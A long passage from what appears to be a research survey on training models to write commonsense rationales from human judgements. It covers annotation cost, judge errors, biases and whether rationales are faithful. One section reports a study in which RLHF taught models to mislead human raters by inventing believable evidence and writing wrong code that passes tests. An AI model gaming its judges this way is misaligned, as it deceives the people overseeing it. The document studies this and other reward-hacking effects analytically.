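| Before training | 9 of 66 | 4 of 66 |
| After one round | 42 of 66 | 8 of 66 |
| After two rounds | 44 of 66 | 26 of 66 |
| Original model retrained on both rounds' rationales | 51 of 66 | 28 of 66 |

The jump from 9 to 42 is far too large to be chance, but the later differences in acceptable rationales are small enough that they could be. The first round mostly turned unusable rationales into satisfactory ones, and excellent ones became common only in the second round. The results seem to count only the best of several rationales for each photograph. If so, a single rationale from the same model would be acceptable less often.

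Brack and colleagues don't report how much human work the improvement took. They write only that "we rated" the explanations, which suggests they did the rating themselves. They don't give the number of raters or ratings, or say whether the raters knew which version of the model had written each rationale. They used 12 wordings of the question and answer. If they drew 25 candidates for each wording, as they did for VQA-X, there would have been up to 300 candidates per photograph and up to 62,400 for the training set, before the automatic check removed the gibberish.

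No one wrote explanations for the same photographs, either. Writing one for each of the 208 training photographs would take about three and a half hours at a minute each. The test therefore shows that human judgements can improve a model's rationales considerably, but not that written explanations would have improved them less.

### When judging takes less time than writing

Suppose a judge needs t_j seconds to assess a candidate, a writer needs t_w seconds to write an explanation, and each candidate has probability p of being fitting. The judge will need 1/p candidates on average to find a fitting one. Judging is therefore quicker if

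t_j / p < t_w, which is the same as p > t_j / t_w

If judging a candidate takes 5 seconds and writing takes 60, judging is quicker when more than 8.3% of candidates are fitting. At the measured pace of about 7.5 seconds per judgement, the threshold is 12.5%. The 60 seconds for writing is an assumption. If writing took two minutes, the threshold would halve to about 6.3%.

Prices give another rough estimate of the threshold. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid the equivalent of 4 cents per verdict. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written training example. Dividing the first price by the second would put the threshold between 4% and 8%, but the prices come from different tasks and the written examples weren't explanations.

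In the first round on VQA-X, MAGMA was far below all of these thresholds, at least as measured by the overlap score. GPT-3 was above them. Wiegreffe and colleagues' results imply that a typical worker accepted at least 42% of GPT-3's sampled explanations for CommonsenseQA and at least 19% for SNLI. A single judge would then spend at most 18 seconds per accepted explanation on CommonsenseQA and at most 39 seconds on SNLI.

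A stricter standard can reverse this result. If three people judge every candidate and all three have to accept it, each candidate takes 22.5 seconds of human time. Given how often all three judges accept GPT-3's explanations, each accepted explanation then takes 90 seconds on CommonsenseQA and over three minutes on SNLI. Sending a candidate to the second judge only if the first accepts it would reduce this time.

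But it isn't fair to hold candidates to a strict standard and accept whatever writers produce. If people check the written explanations too and accept a share q of them, judging is quicker when

p > q · t_j / (t_w + t_j)

If q is 78%, as Narang and colleagues' raters found for e-SNLI, the threshold is 8.7%. If q is 16%, as they found for CoS-E, the threshold drops to 1.8%, so even a weak model is worth judging.

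The threshold also has to apply to each item separately. Suppose each candidate rationale has a 50% chance of fitting for half of the items and a 2% chance for the other half. The average is 26%, well above the threshold, but judging would take 15 seconds for an easy item and over six minutes for a hard one. It is much quicker to choose a rationale for the easy items and write one for the hard ones.

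Nobody knows in advance which items are hard, but a rule limits the time spent on each one. If the judge rejects eight candidates, which takes about a minute, the judge writes an explanation instead. No item then takes more than about two minutes, or more than twice as long as it would have if the judge had known its difficulty from the start. The rule also keeps hard items that selection alone would leave out of the training set.

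All of this assumes that a selected rationale and a written one are equally useful in training. If one written explanation is worth w selected rationales, the original threshold becomes

p > w · t_j / t_w

With w = 3, the rough figure for random items on VQA-X, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 37.5%. GPT-3 would still meet the threshold on CommonsenseQA with a single judge, but might not on SNLI. Written explanations were worth more in the VQA-X experiment mostly because they covered a representative set of items, so choosing rationales for the easy items and writing them for the hard ones should bring w closer to 1.

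### Four written examples against 500 comparisons

For some tasks, a few demonstrations can achieve more than hundreds of judgements. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write as one particular person would. Their method, DITTO, works from fewer than ten texts by that person:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's texts.
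2. Have the model write several texts of its own for the same prompts.
3. Treat the person's text as better than anything the model has written, and the model's later texts as better than its earlier ones.
4. Train the model with DPO on these pairs, then return to the second step.

Most of the pairs (70%) compare the person's text with the model's latest attempts, and 20% compare it with earlier attempts. The remaining 10% compare the model's attempts from different stages with each other. The person makes no judgements, because the method assumes that their text is always better.

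To compare DITTO with ordinary preference feedback, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of texts from Mistral 7B, a small instruction-following model. Shaikh and colleagues trained one copy of the model with DITTO on the four demonstrations and others with DPO on up to 500 of the pairs. Even with all 500, the DPO version didn't match the style of the demonstrations.

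They think this happened because the person's style was unlike anything Mistral would write on its own. If both texts in a pair sound like a standard AI assistant, choosing the better one reveals little about how this person writes. In terms of coverage, p was close to zero.

That explains only part of the result. In a second version of the test, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on the demonstrations, then sampled the pairs from the fine-tuned model, so the texts should have been closer to the right style. Comparisons now helped, but matching DITTO still took more than 500 of them.

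The difference in human time is probably large too. Wiegreffe and colleagues' raters needed about 30 seconds to compare two short explanations. At that pace, 500 comparisons take over four hours, so the two methods would take equal time only if each demonstration took more than an hour to write. Comparing emails is slower still because they are longer than the explanations.

However, the experiment was very small. It involved one person, who had helped design the method, and the researchers measured success on 20 pairs of outputs. The two methods also differed in more than the kind of feedback, because DITTO repeatedly generated new pairs while the 500 judged pairs stayed the same. In a separate test with other authors' texts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when it generated all its samples at the start instead of repeatedly.

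A larger user study supports the value of demonstrations, though it didn't include training on comparisons. Sixteen people wrote four example emails each, then chose between new emails from different systems without knowing which system wrote which. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, and plain fine-tuning on the same emails won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% with the emails in its prompt and 46.9% with instructions the participants wrote themselves.

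Judging samples suits everyday explanations better than personal style, because a model is more likely to produce a good one to choose. Almost anyone would accept a giraffe's long neck as a good reason, and a model trained on ordinary text is likely to mention it eventually, whereas it may never produce an individual's way of signing off an email. DITTO's result is therefore a better guide for rationales that have to follow unusual conventions, such as those of a particular profession, than for common sense. For common sense, it is still a reason to look at some samples first, because if none of them is close to what people want, a few written examples will save a lot of judging.

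### Correcting a candidate

The participants in that study could start their emails from a draft by GPT-4, and on average they changed nearly half of it. Correcting a draft takes more work than accepting or rejecting it, but the corrected version contains information that the draft didn't.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used corrections to stop a vision-language model called Muffin from describing things that weren't in the picture (hallucination). Annotators went through about 1,400 of its responses and rewrote only the parts that were wrong. On average, a corrected response was 64 words long and had between two and three corrected passages. Each corrected response and its original formed a pair for training with a variant of DPO.

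The two texts in such a pair are mostly identical, so the difference between them is exactly what the annotator objected to. The variant strengthens this signal by giving extra weight to the corrected words. It replaces the log probability of a response with

(1 / N) · [ Σ log p(unchanged words) + γ · Σ log p(corrected words) ]

N = number of unchanged words + γ · number of corrected words

Yu and colleagues set γ to 5. If an annotator corrected 8 words in a 64-word response, and each word counted as one token, those words would carry 42% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in ordinary DPO. The extra weight reduced the share of responses with hallucinations only slightly, from 57.5% to 55.5%, or by about three responses in a test of 146.

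Corrections reduced the share of responses that mentioned non-existent objects from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% reduction in the paper's headline. The share with any kind of hallucination fell less, from 74.7% to 55.5%. About half of that drop came from fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers about pictures, which had already reduced the share to 65.1%. That fine-tuning didn't reduce mentions of non-existent objects, so the corrections probably caused that reduction.

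Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF, in which annotators had judged whole responses. About 200 corrections reduced hallucination as much as these rankings did. The two datasets came from different research groups and may differ in other ways, so the ratio of ten rankings to one correction is only approximate. If it holds, a correction could take up to ten times as long as a ranking and still be worthwhile.

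Yu and colleagues count examples but don't compare how long each kind of feedback takes. According to the 2025 survey *Data Security in Large Language Models*, the extra annotation cost limits how well corrections scale to large and varied datasets.

Corrections are most useful when a long text has a small, identifiable error. A 60-word rationale about a kitchen might describe the oven and refrigerator correctly but add a dishwasher that isn't there, and an annotator can delete that detail in a few seconds. Short rationales rarely fail this way, so correcting them offers little that choosing or writing one doesn't. To turn "they are standing and eating" into a good reason for "giraffe", the annotator has to replace almost every word, which amounts to writing a new rationale.

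### Explaining a preference

A judge can also give a reason for a choice. A person who prefers "it has a long neck" to "they are standing and eating" might explain that zebras also stand and eat. Without that reason, the choice doesn't show whether the problem was the content, the length or the grammar.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, built this idea into DPO. Their model learns which response is better and also learns to write the reason r for the preference. The loss for one example is

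L = L_DPO − γ log π(r | x, y_w preferred to y_l)

where γ now sets how much the reasons count. On a dataset of general instructions called Orca, ordinary DPO levelled off after about 9,000 pairs, when the trained model won about 60% of comparisons with the version that hadn't had preference training. With reasons attached, the model reached the same level after 3,000 pairs and eventually won more than 66%.

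AI models wrote all the reasons, usually the same model that was in training, so this wasn't a test of reasons from people. In that form, the method cuts the number of preference labels to a third and adds no human work. If people had to write the reasons, the saving would depend on how long they took. Let t be the time for a comparison and t_r the extra time for a reason. Three thousand explained comparisons take less time than 9,000 bare ones if

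3,000 · (t + t_r) < 9,000 · t, or t_r < 2t

If a comparison takes 30 seconds, writing the reason would have to take less than a minute. That seems feasible for a short note but not for a careful paragraph. Just and colleagues found that general reasons, such as a response being clear and direct, helped the model improve faster than detailed ones, perhaps because the same points apply to many examples.

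However, the reasons have to be relevant. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each pair had one from a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the correct reasons. A model trained on reasons with reversed meanings won 10%. Careless reasons from hurried workers could therefore do more harm than no reasons.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because GPT-4o judged all these comparisons. On Orca, the reasons also cut the average response length from 2,021 to 364. Just and colleagues observe that responses become much shorter when the reasons praise conciseness. The model may have learned from the reasons mainly to be brief, which would be useful on that dataset but might not help where good answers have to be long.

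### Dividing a budget

People can write some training examples and judge others, and the best split depends on the budget. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this in over 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school maths, and budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Written examples made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget, and the rest were preference pairs. Models trained on any written examples first, then on any preference pairs with DPO.

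With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, written examples alone worked best. With more, spending most of the budget on preferences usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them written, did as well as 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them written.

These results assume that a written example and a preference cost the same. For human annotation, Raghavendra and colleagues estimated that a written example costs $0.50 to $1.00, compared this with a reported price of $0.67 for a preference, and concluded that writing costs one to two times as much. They then recalculated the results for maths and instruction following, with the cost of a written example ranging from a fifth of the cost of a preference to ten times as much. Preferences remained the better use of a large budget unless written examples were much cheaper.

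Leaving out written examples hurt results, especially in maths. The untrained models often answered in a word or a phrase, even when the prompt told them to work step by step. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, so it was slow to teach a style the model hardly used. Training first on written solutions, with less than 10% of the budget, fixed this and raised results on maths and similar tasks by 15% to 20%. BLIP, the vision-language model that usually repeated its answer when asked for a reason, would probably need written examples first too.

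None of the four tasks involved explaining a given answer, and GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpfulness of responses. The preference pairs mostly came from existing datasets, so they could contain text the model being trained would never have written. Brack and colleagues' method uses no such outside text. It trains on accepted rationales in the same way as on written examples, so DPO's difficulty with an unfamiliar style doesn't directly apply to it.

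Their results do show an advantage to writing explanations when the budget is small. After the first round on ACT-X, MAGMA had 88 accepted rationales and a validation score of 24.8. With 88 human-written explanations instead, it scored about 51. Selection didn't pass that level until the fourth round, when it had 1,438 accepted rationales. Writing 88 explanations at a minute each takes about an hour and a half, and a model that starts from 51 should also produce better candidates for people to judge. Brack and colleagues didn't try starting with written explanations and then switching to selection, so the number of rounds of judging this would save is unknown.

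## Errors and biases in the judge

A quick judgement is useful only if it is usually right, because Brack and colleagues' method has no later step that corrects it. If a judge accepts "they are standing and eating" as a reason for the answer "giraffe", the sentence joins the training set, and MAGMA trains on it in every later round. MAGMA then becomes more likely to write similar sentences, which the same judge rates. A wrong rejection usually does less damage, because it loses only one training example and MAGMA may write a similar rationale in the next round.

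### How wrong verdicts spread

Suppose a share g of the candidates are good. The judge wrongly accepts a share f of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share r of the good ones. The share of bad rationales among those accepted is then

(1 − g) · f / [(1 − g) · f + g · (1 − r)]

Wiegreffe and colleagues' vote counts give a rough idea of realistic error rates. If every explanation is either good or bad, and the three workers who judged it made their mistakes independently, the votes on the test explanations imply that a worker accepted about 80% of the good explanations and 15% of the bad ones for CommonsenseQA, and 78% and 8% for SNLI. "Good" only means the kind of explanation that most of these workers accepted, so the estimate can't reveal a mistake that they all made.

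The table uses rounded rates, with f = 10% and r = 20%, and gives the share of bad rationales among those accepted.

| Good candidates | One judge | Two of three judges | All three judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 23% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 75% | 43% | 4% |

The same judge does far more harm when the model is weak. In the first round on VQA-X, at most 4% of MAGMA's candidates passed the overlap test. If that was the true share of good candidates, a single human judge with these error rates would have filled three-quarters of the training set with bad rationales. Requiring three acceptances solves this but discards about half of the good candidates.

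Random mistakes become less common over repeated rounds. With these rates, a good rationale is eight times as likely to be accepted as a bad one, so each round of selection multiplies the odds of a good rationale by eight. If each new model wrote good and bad rationales in the same proportions as its training set, the share of good ones would rise from 4% to 25%, then 73%, then 96%. Real training doesn't copy these proportions so exactly, but the share of good ones would still rise.

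Mistakes that follow a pattern behave differently because they can build up over repeated rounds. Suppose 2% of the candidate rationales are well written but empty, and the judge accepts 90% of them. Another 30% are good, and the rest are obviously bad. On the same assumption, empty rationales make up 5.5% of the accepted ones after the first round and 15% after the eighth. By then the obviously bad ones have disappeared, so the average approval rate has risen even though the share of empty rationales has grown.

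Random mistakes are less likely to cancel out when there are few judgements. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time, the majority of three verdicts on the same kind of reason is wrong about 10% of the time, while the majority of 25 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In the first round on ACT-X, MAGMA had only 88 accepted rationales, so a few mistakes about one kind of activity could have decided what it learned about that activity.

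### How far people agree

Comparing several people's verdicts shows how much of this error is random. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure Wiegreffe and colleagues use, is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same explanation that differ. D_e is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the explanations. In the SNLI test set, the three judges unanimously rejected 678 of the 1,250 explanations, unanimously accepted 181 and split on 391. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, so D_o = 2/3 × 391/1,250 = 0.209. The judges accepted 29.3% of the explanations overall, so D_e = 2 × 0.293 × 0.707 = 0.415. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.209/0.415 = 0.50.

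This is higher than the overall 0.39 that Wiegreffe and colleagues give for SNLI, but that figure is probably too low, because their own breakdown ranges from 0.47 to 0.51. For CommonsenseQA, the breakdown gives 0.32 for the training and validation data and 0.40 for the test set, which fits the overall 0.34. Two judges still gave the same verdict on about 70% of the CommonsenseQA test explanations, but they would have agreed on about half by chance.

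Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by screening their workers. Candidates needed an approval rate above 98% on more than 5,000 earlier tasks and then had to pass a paid exam, which the researchers graded against their own answers. The first 17 people to take it scored between 5 and 14 out of 18, and the researchers set the pass mark at the median, 11. SNLI workers also had to get at least seven of eight questions right in a second exam.

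Wiegreffe and colleagues also removed workers who were unreasonably fast or whose removal substantially improved alpha, the measure of agreement, and had other people redo their work. This probably caught careless workers, but removing people who lower alpha raises it automatically, and can also exclude those who apply a consistent but unusual standard. The researchers didn't compare their workers with unselected ones, so the effect of the exams is unknown.

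Training the filter on three verdicts per explanation instead of one raised its accuracy only slightly, and only on CommonsenseQA, but it made the results more stable. The standard error across five training runs fell from 2.8 to 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA and from 1.8 to 0.7 on SNLI. Using more judges can average out random errors, but it does not remove a preference they all share.

### What approval rewards

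Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the overall verdicts with ratings of separate qualities to see what made people approve of an explanation. They pooled GPT-3's explanations for both tasks with the human-written ones from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. In the table, generality means raters could judge whether the explanation was true without seeing the question. The last two columns give alpha for the ratings of GPT-3's explanations.

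| Quality | Correlation with approval | Agreement, CommonsenseQA | Agreement, SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Generality | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Support for the answer | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Truth | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Amount of information | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| New information | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 |

All of these correlations are weak. Grammar has the highest correlation, but CoS-E may account for part of it, since its explanations had both the worst grammar and the lowest approval. Such a difference between datasets can produce a correlation even if grammar doesn't affect how people judge two otherwise similar explanations.

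The low figure for new information is also hard to interpret, because the raters hardly agreed on what counted as new, and a rating that is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. (The agreement of −0.01 on grammar is less worrying, because nearly all of GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations were grammatical, which left little variation for alpha to measure.) These results suggest that an explanation can win approval without providing new information, but they don't prove that people are indifferent to it.

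*Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) tests whether a model's rationales help people answer questions, and finds that existing ones fall far short. Rationales tend to be more useful when they are concise or add something new. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, approval barely tracked whether a rationale added something new, which matters if the rationale is supposed to help someone. A judge who sees the correct answer beside the rationale may also overrate the rationale, because "it is a giraffe" sounds less empty to someone who already knows that the animal is a giraffe.

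The remedy in that study is to estimate how much a rationale helps with similar questions it wasn't written for. For example, "Giraffes have long necks" helps with other pictures of giraffes, whereas "it is a giraffe" doesn't. The researchers based an automatic score, GEN-U, on this idea and used it to make models' rationales more useful while keeping most of the models' accuracy.

### Confidence and length

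People also tend to miss mistakes in text that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously when writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

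The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also judged that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that the cautious answers contained fewer. Cautious answers were often shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

In another group's ratings, overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complex language (0.53). As Hosking and colleagues point out, good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. The missed errors are better evidence, because the researchers had their own count of errors to compare against.

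One remedy is to ask raters about each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this with 10 types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevance. Some of the answers they showed raters had been written for a different request, which made them irrelevant but no less factual. Raters marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the other ratings.

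Separate questions can still reveal problems that one overall score hides. When Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with the marked errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. They suggest using trained raters, giving precise instructions and carefully combining several people's ratings, but didn't measure how much any of these would help.

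Length can mislead judges in a similar way. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained to earn predicted upvotes, based on data from a question-and-answer site, wrote longer, lower-quality answers. A rationale of five or six words leaves little room for tone or padding, so both problems should matter more for the paragraph-long explanations that newer models write.

### When training makes mistakes more convincing

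If people approve of some wrong answers, training a model on their approval may teach it to write more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, the method behind InstructGPT. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

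Raters then assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts. The last two columns in the table cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
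| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, verdicts on arguments for an answer | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences from users of a chatbot site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but with the first kind of reward, the raters' overall error rate on passages rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Most raters became less accurate, even though they spent as much time as before.

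Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option at first and ending with the other. After training, it kept to one line of argument, invented more believable evidence and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

The first reward was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit, yet the acceptance of wrong answers rose as much as it did with general preferences. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on whether the answers were correct, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. Models can't be trained this way on everyday rationales, because no answer key lists every good reason.

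The danger is probably smaller in Brack and colleagues' setting. The model explains an answer that is already correct, so it can't argue for a wrong one. A judge can also check a claim like "there is an oven and refrigerator" against a photograph in seconds, while Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a long passage. Training on selected samples usually puts less pressure on a model to exploit the judge than reinforcement learning does. But longer rationales, or ones about facts the judge can't see in the picture, would make the conditions more like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

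### Whose common sense

Some disagreement between judges isn't error, because people differ in what they find obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) defines common sense as a system of beliefs that members of a community share, rather than a set of facts beyond dispute. It scores a model as it would a person, by how often the model agrees with the majority across statements. It also treats a model as a population of simulated respondents and measures how closely their opinions follow those of real people from statement to statement.

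On this definition, a rationale is common sense only relative to some group, and the existing training data comes from small groups. Fourteen workers gave all 15,000 SNLI verdicts that Wiegreffe and colleagues used to train and tune their filter, and 34 workers gave those for CommonsenseQA. Each worker lived in one of five mainly English-speaking countries. Even within this group, all three judges agreed on only 56% of the CommonsenseQA test explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that verdicts may vary significantly between populations, but they didn't collect any from elsewhere.

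Taking the majority vote makes the data look more certain than the judges were. If two judges accept a rationale and one rejects it, the filter is trained to accept it, whether the third judge was careless or came from a place where the reason makes no sense. Keeping the individual votes and some information about who cast them would let later users distinguish these cases.

Relying on a small group of judges matters most when the question is moral. In Brack and colleagues' experiment, a photograph counted as immoral if the people who rated the SMID photographs had given it an average moral score below 2 out of 5. Every prompt then stated that the picture was immoral and asked why, so MAGMA was never asked whether it was. The raters then decided which reasons were good.

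These decisions also affected what MAGMA wrote about photographs the raters had not seen. It learned from accepted rationales for some pictures to mention bullying in others. This generalisation is the method's purpose, but a narrow or disputed moral view would generalise in the same way. Brack and colleagues published the labelled rationales, so people with other backgrounds could rate them again and find out which verdicts depend on who the raters are.

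Another remedy is to use more than one standard. Dey and colleagues have separate models for five countries, although these use rationales to predict preferences rather than to explain answers to people. One standard is probably enough for pictures of giraffes, but for reasons about manners, family or morality, a developer would at least need to know whether people from the places where the model will be used accept the same rationales.

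### Errors of the overlap score

ROUGE-L applies the same rule to every rationale, but it measures shared wording rather than meaning. In the example of the man who is enjoying himself, the reference explanation is "he has a smile on his face". MAGMA wrote exactly that before training and scored 1.0. After one round of training it wrote "he is smiling", which means the same, and scored 0.2. ROUGE-L counted only "he" as a match because it treats "smile" and "smiling" as different words.

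The giraffe example is worse. The reference explanation is "they are tall and have spots". "They are standing and eating" explains nothing, but it scored 0.5 because it shares "they", "are" and "and" with the reference. "It has long legs and neck" scored 0.0 in Brack and colleagues' results, although it is a much better reason.

How much harm this does depends on how a method uses the score. Brack and colleagues required a score of at least 0.7, so they would have rejected both giraffe rationales, and the only harm would have been discarding the good one. If someone instead used the score to make pairs for DPO, the standing-and-eating rationale would be preferred, and training would steer the model away from mentioning legs and necks.

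Brack and colleagues cite earlier case studies in which overlap scores didn't correlate significantly with human ratings, particularly when the texts were mediocre or good. The scores were better at spotting very poor text. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* likewise finds that similarity to a human-written rationale is a poor guide to how useful a rationale is. An overlap score can therefore help remove gibberish before people judge the rest, but it shouldn't be used to choose between two sensible rationales.

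### Shortcuts in trained filters

A filter trained on human verdicts can learn superficial signs of quality instead of checking whether a reason fits. This is probably why Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter did far better than chance even when it saw only the explanation.

The shortcut seems to have mattered more for T5-Large, a smaller filter they also trained. On CommonsenseQA, it chose a unanimously approved explanation for 49.8% of questions when it saw only the explanation, and for 55.4% when it also saw the question and answer. With the explanation alone, it therefore achieved 77% of its full improvement over random choice, compared with 57% for T0-3B. Some of this may be legitimate, since a filter can reject an ungrammatical or false sentence without seeing the question. But a filter that relies on grammar and truth would also approve a true, well-written sentence about the wrong question.

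The full filter's success rate fell slightly when seven new workers judged the SNLI test explanations. However, fewer items then had an explanation that all three judges accepted, so even a perfect filter's success rate would have fallen from 52.4% to 46.4%. Relative to that maximum, the filter did about as well as before, reaching 75% of it compared with 74%.

The full filter also generalized better to the new workers' verdicts than the filter that was given only the explanation. Average precision measures how well a filter ranks acceptable explanations above unacceptable ones across the whole set. With the new workers, the full filter's average precision rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.5, while the explanation-only filter's fell from 30.6 to 25.9. The full filter therefore wasn't just reproducing the first group's preferences, although both groups came from the same five countries.

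### Length, style and self-preference in AI judges

Presentation can also sway AI judges and the models that learn from their choices. In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) examined four sets of preference pairs for vision-language models, all made with AI models. The preferred and rejected responses differed in length by 15 to 27 tokens on average. They also differed widely in wording, so a model could often learn to tell them apart without learning which one described the picture correctly.

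The remedy is to make the rejected response differ from the correct one only in the part that matters for the question. GPT-4o created the rejected responses in VaPR, a set of 30,000 pairs, by editing correct ones in this way. For example, it changed "There are four planes visible in the image" to say there were six. The average difference in length was only three tokens. Some bias remained, since the rejected response was longer in 79% of pairs, though usually by just one token. People checked 500 pairs and found that 97% met the requirements.

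DPO on these pairs improved average results on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5VL. Fine-tuning on the correct responses alone made the models worse, so the gains came from the contrast with the near misses. DPO also reduced the models' excess of "yes" answers, although they then tended to answer "no" more often than "yes".

Wadhawan and colleagues also compared VaPR, their set of pairs, with POVID, an older set. The model trained on POVID soon ranked every pair correctly, which they take as a sign that it was using length and style. The model trained on VaPR improved more slowly, but its final results were 4% to 6% better than with POVID or another set, SIMA. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that length and style caused the difference, because the sets also contain different questions and errors.

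For rationales, a near miss for "it has a long neck" might be "it has a long trunk". The two have the same length and style, so the model has to learn which animal has which feature. Such pairs wouldn't teach it to avoid "it is a giraffe", which is true but explains nothing, so a training set would also need edited examples of empty reasons. The VaPR benchmarks test answers to questions about images and don't measure whether people find a rationale convincing.

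An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own writing, which researchers call self-preference. The risk is greatest when one model both writes and ranks the candidates, as in SIMA. The preferred and rejected responses in SIMA's data were often nearly identical, and 20% of the pairs were duplicates. A model trained on the pairs ranked about half of them correctly, no better than chance. This shows that a model may learn little from ranking its own similar attempts, though it doesn't demonstrate self-preference. A judge from a different model family would be less likely to share the writer's habits, and a sample of human verdicts could show whether the judge has other biases.

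Developers can also search a reward model for biases nobody has thought of. *RewardExplainer* does this with explanations of why one response scored higher than another. If an explanation names a feature unrelated to quality, the researchers add that feature to responses people had rejected and retrain the reward model to keep scoring the better response higher. They report less exploitation of such features on two benchmarks and little loss of general judging ability. However, even with the best version of their explainer, fewer than half of the proposed features both raised the score when added to a response and lowered it when removed, so developers need to check the suspected biases before retraining a judge on them.

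## Whether approved rationales reflect the model's actual reasons

Even a judge with none of these faults couldn't tell from a rationale how the model reached its answer. Suppose one model recognises giraffes by their necks, and another by the dry grassland that usually surrounds them in photographs. Both answer "giraffe" and write "it has a long neck". A good judge would accept the rationale in both cases, since it is true and supports the answer, but it is faithful only for the model that relies on necks.

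In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality can't measure its faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to check its explanation wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations for a model to learn from. Comparing a model's explanations with human-written ones doesn't measure faithfulness either, because the human-written ones reflect what people think the model should have done.

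Training on approval can even make rationales less faithful. For the model that relies on grassland, the faithful rationale would be "there is dry grass behind it". Any sensible judge would reject that as a reason for "giraffe", so preference training would make the model less likely to write it.

Approval might still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if plausible explanations were usually faithful too. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on e-SNLI and on ComVE, a commonsense dataset. However, the sample was small, and GPT-4o rated the plausibility. The correlation also seems to be between models, with larger and instruction-tuned ones doing better on both measures, so it doesn't show that the most convincing of one model's 25 candidates is also the most faithful.

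### Explaining an answer the model didn't choose

Brack's and Wiegreffe's studies weren't designed to answer this question. Brack and colleagues state that an explanation in their sense "does not target the interpretability of the model's output". They supplied the dataset's answers to compare models fairly, so MAGMA made no decision of its own for the rationale to explain.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether raters judged GPT-3's explanations differently when GPT-3 would have chosen the answer it was explaining. They had it answer the test questions itself, without any explanations in the prompt. It got 50.8% right on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SNLI, both better than guessing. They then compared the ratings of its explanations for the questions it got right with those for the questions it got wrong. In the table, −1 means every rater said no and 1 means every rater said yes.

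| Rating | CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 chose the answer | CommonsenseQA, it chose another | SNLI, GPT-3 chose the answer | SNLI, it chose another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supports the answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Adds new information | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

On CommonsenseQA, about three-quarters of raters' verdicts on the explanations were favourable, whether or not GPT-3 had chosen the answer being explained. On SNLI, raters slightly preferred explanations of answers it hadn't chosen. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's explanations aren't faithful enough for real-world use and could lead people to trust the model without good reason.

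On CommonsenseQA, however, raters judged that explanations supported the answer noticeably better when GPT-3 had chosen it, so its choice had some effect on the text. The filter is trained on the overall verdicts, which did not show this difference.

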